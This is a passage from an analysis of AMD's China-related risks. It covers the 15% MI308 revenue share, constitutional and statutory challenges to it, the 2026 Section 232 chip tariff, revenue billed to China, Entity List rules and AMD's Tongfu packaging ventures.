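The notes to the 2025 accounts identify no such payment or liability, and neither does the breakdown of accrued liabilities (costs a company has incurred but not yet paid) in AMD's report for the first quarter of 2026. This doesn't prove that AMD paid or owed nothing, because the breakdown's line for other accrued expenses, $957 million at the end of 2025, could include $58.5 million without a separate label.

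US accounting rules require a company to record a loss from an uncertain claim when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. AMD could easily estimate the amount here, so the harder judgement is whether it would probably have to pay. AMD may have decided that the government's expectation of payment, without a regulation, didn't make a loss probable. The filings are also consistent with AMD having recorded an amount too small to disclose separately.

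### The legal dispute

Critics of the arrangement rely mainly on two laws. The first is the Export Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has enforced it strictly, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it unanimously struck down a port charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The Court held that the charge was a tax, not a fee for using harbours as the government had claimed, because the value of a cargo doesn't track how much harbour service a ship uses. A charge of 15% of revenue looks even less like a fee for a service, since reviewing a licence for $400 million of chips doesn't cost the Commerce Department ten times as much as reviewing one for $40 million.

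The second is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs most US export licences and forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. On this view, the Act bars the government from selling export licences even if the Constitution allows it. One policy reason for the ban is that licence revenue would give the government an incentive to approve exports it would otherwise refuse on security grounds.

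The government's simplest defence is that the companies agreed to pay. A tax is compulsory, but Nvidia and AMD could have avoided the payment by not selling the chips. Because the government can refuse a licence altogether, it could argue that offering one on terms the companies accept leaves them better off. It could also argue that the fee ban covers only charges for handling an application, not a share of later sales.

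The government could also argue that an MI308 sold to China isn't "exported from any State" in the constitutional sense. TSMC makes the wafers for all of AMD's GPUs at advanced process sizes, and contractors in China, Malaysia and Taiwan do nearly all of the assembly and final testing, so an MI308 can go from a factory in Asia to a customer in China without entering the United States. US export rules still apply to such a chip, but it's debatable whether the constitutional phrase does.

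The argument from consent is weaker than the geographical one. Courts have often held that the government can't use its power to withhold a benefit to obtain something the Constitution forbids it to demand. Trump also described the money as the price of approval, which makes the payment look less voluntary and ties it more closely to the licence application. The geographical argument answers only the constitutional objection. The fee ban applies wherever the chips are made, so it is probably the critics' stronger argument.

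A court may never decide the question. Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest right to sue the government, but both need further licences from it. AMD reported no material legal proceedings at the end of 2025.

### The tariff of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The government would take 25%, and he said the same approach would apply to AMD. This time the government used a tariff, a 25% duty on certain advanced chips that Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. Section 232 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

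The duty covers chips in a narrow performance range that includes the H200 and AMD's MI325. It exempts chips imported for US data centers and several other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that pass through the US on their way to other countries. The MI325 does so because AMD's licences require a US inspection.

| | MI308 | MI325 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 15% | 25% |
| Calculated on | Revenue from licensed sales to China | Value of the chips on import |
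| Legal form | Expectation voiced by officials | Tariff under Section 232 |
| Published rule | None, according to AMD | Presidential proclamation |

The tariff is easier to defend legally than the revenue share. It is a duty on imports, which the Export Clause doesn't mention, and it isn't a fee for a licence application. The Supreme Court also upheld licence fees on imported oil under Section 232 in 1976. A challenger could still argue that the government has created an export tax in two steps, by requiring the chips to enter the country and then taxing their entry. After the inspection, an MI325 bound for China does leave from a US state, so the government couldn't argue otherwise. But to accept the challenge, a court would have to treat what is formally an import duty as an export tax.

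The tariff doesn't appear to have replaced the 15% share for the MI308. AMD's reports for the first two quarters of 2026 repeat the three sentences about the 15% word for word, then add the MI325 licences and the tariff. They also give the net figure of $440 million instead of the original $800 million charge and its partial reversal. By the second report, a year had passed since officials first said they expected the 15% share, and AMD still knew of no published regulation.

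The two charges create different kinds of uncertainty for investors. AMD can calculate the tariff before it ships an MI325 and include it in the price, but it has to price the MI308 without knowing whether the government will ever collect the 15% revenue share.

### Sales billed to China

Most of AMD's business with China does not involve the MI308. China, including Hong Kong, was AMD's second-largest source of revenue by customer billing location in 2025, after the United States.

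| Millions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,837 | 8,693 | 11,363 | 32.8% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 3,417 | 6,231 | 7,751 | 22.4% |
| Taiwan | 1,841 | 3,301 | 5,186 | 15.0% |
| Singapore | 2,231 | 3,614 | 4,284 | 12.4% |
| Other regions | 7,354 | 3,946 | 6,055 | 17.5% |

AMD's sales billed to China more than doubled from 2023 to 2025. Their share of revenue rose from 15.1% in 2023 to 24.2% in 2024, then fell to 22.4% in 2025 because AMD's other sales grew faster.

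The billing location is where AMD sends the invoice, which may not be where the chip ends up. A computer maker with a purchasing office in Hong Kong might put AMD processors in laptops that it sells in Europe, and AMD would count the sale as Chinese. But if a Chinese company buys servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, AMD may bill the manufacturer and count the sale under Taiwan. The $7,751 million therefore doesn't measure Chinese demand for AMD's chips, and AMD gives no figure that does.

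The MI308 can account for only a small part of the year's billings to China. Fourth-quarter MI308 sales of $390 million equal 5% of them. AMD may also have sold some MI308s in the first quarter, before the licence requirement, but it doesn't give a figure in the 10-K. AMD estimated $1.5 billion in lost sales for the rest of the year, or about $500 million a quarter. Even if first-quarter sales were that high, the MI308 would make up only about 11% of the billings. The rest must come from AMD's other products, such as PC and server processors, though AMD doesn't break down each country's figures by product.

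This makes MI308 sales a poor guide to what AMD could lose. A 10% fall in all sales billed to China would cost AMD about $775 million in annual revenue, roughly twice its MI308 sales in the fourth quarter. Broader trade measures could cause such a fall even if the rules on AI chips stayed the same. AMD warns that retaliatory tariffs could reduce demand and that China may adopt policies that favour domestic products.

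### Harms AMD has already incurred

Risk factors mostly describe what "may" or "could" happen, which can hide harm that has already occurred. The net MI308 charge is the clearest case, because AMD recorded it in the audited accounts. AMD can only estimate its lost MI308 sales, since nobody can know exactly what Chinese customers would have bought.

AMD also treats the help that US export controls give Chinese chipmakers as a present harm, though it doesn't quantify it. The harm could outlast the controls, because a customer that has adapted its software and data centers to a Chinese chip has less reason to return when AMD gets a licence. AMD has an interest in making this argument because it would benefit from looser controls, but the argument is plausible, and Chinese policy also pushes customers toward domestic chips.

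AMD also still holds stakes in two joint ventures with Higon Information Technology, a Chinese company it calls THATIC. The ventures date from 2016, when AMD licensed processor technology to them for the Chinese server market. In June 2019 BIS put THATIC and the ventures on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that generally can't receive US-controlled goods or technology without a licence. AMD says it is complying with the restrictions, but it may not receive the benefits it expected from the ventures, including royalties on the technology it had already licensed.

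### What new US rules could do

AMD could lose sales of its next chips even if BIS doesn't change the 2023 performance limits. Chips get faster with each generation, so a fixed limit covers more of AMD's products over time. AMD can design a chip to stay below a known limit, but that won't avoid the licence requirement if BIS extends it to chips below the limit, as it did with the MI308.

The AI Diffusion Rule could affect sales well beyond China. BIS issued it in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips to most of the world, with different treatment for different groups of countries. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issue replacements. AMD warns that new rules could delay shipments or require more licences, and it repeated the warning in its report for the second quarter of 2026. For example, AMD might have to wait for a licence before delivering chips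 for a large planned data center in the Middle East or Southeast Asia. With large AI orders, such a delay could move a lot of revenue to a later quarter.

AMD could lose customers and suppliers at short notice if BIS adds them to the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30% of an AMD customer and another owned 25%, the restrictions would apply to that customer even if it wasn't listed itself. AMD would have to trace the ownership of its trading partners to know whether it could deal with them.

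In October 2025 the US government announced a one-year suspension of this ownership rule, due to end in November 2026. AMD pointed out that the government could reimpose the rule at any time.

### Chips that reach China without AMD's approval

AMD sells many of its products through distributors and resellers, and some of these products end up on the gray market, outside its authorised channels. Part of the harm is commercial, because discounted gray-market chips compete with AMD's own sales and stock that AMD can't track makes demand harder to forecast.

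The greater danger with AI chips is that they will be diverted to buyers prohibited by US rules. AMD says it screens customers and transactions, audits distributors and works with law enforcement, but may not be able to eliminate the risk. It could face penalties even for a violation it didn't know about, and it could lose export privileges after a serious compliance failure, which would affect far more than its sales in China. In the risk factor, AMD describes these as possible harms and doesn't report any penalty for diverted chips.

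### The packaging ventures with Tongfu

China is also part of AMD's supply chain. AMD owns 15% of two joint ventures with affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company. The ventures, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, assemble, test and package chips after the wafers leave the foundry. They provide most of AMD's packaging and testing. AMD bought $2.0 billion of these services from them in 2025, up from $1.7 billion in 2024.

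AMD has little money invested in the ventures by comparison. At the end of 2025, its stakes had a book value of $176 million, and it had lent one of the ventures another $100 million. If the ventures stopped working for AMD, the main loss would be sales, because AMD can't sell unpackaged chips. Those chips could be for customers anywhere, so a dispute over China could interrupt deliveries in the United States or Europe.

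The 50% ownership rule makes this dependence riskier. AMD's small stake suggests the Tongfu affiliates own the other 85%. If BIS put Tongfu on the Entity List while the rule was in force, the restrictions would probably cover both ventures, including the one in Malaysia. AMD might then need a licence to send them wafers or technical data. AMD also uses other packaging companies, including Siliconware Precision Industries and King Yuan Electronics, but moving that much work would take time.

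China could disrupt the ventures too. In its second-quarter report, AMD added a warning about two decrees that China's State Council issued in 2026, which expand the authorities' power to investigate and penalise foreign companies that carry out other countries' export controls or sanctions against China. AMD has to follow US export law, but refusing to sell a chip in China could lead to restrictions on its operations there, including the packaging of chips that it sells elsewhere. AMD doesn't report that China has used the decrees against it.
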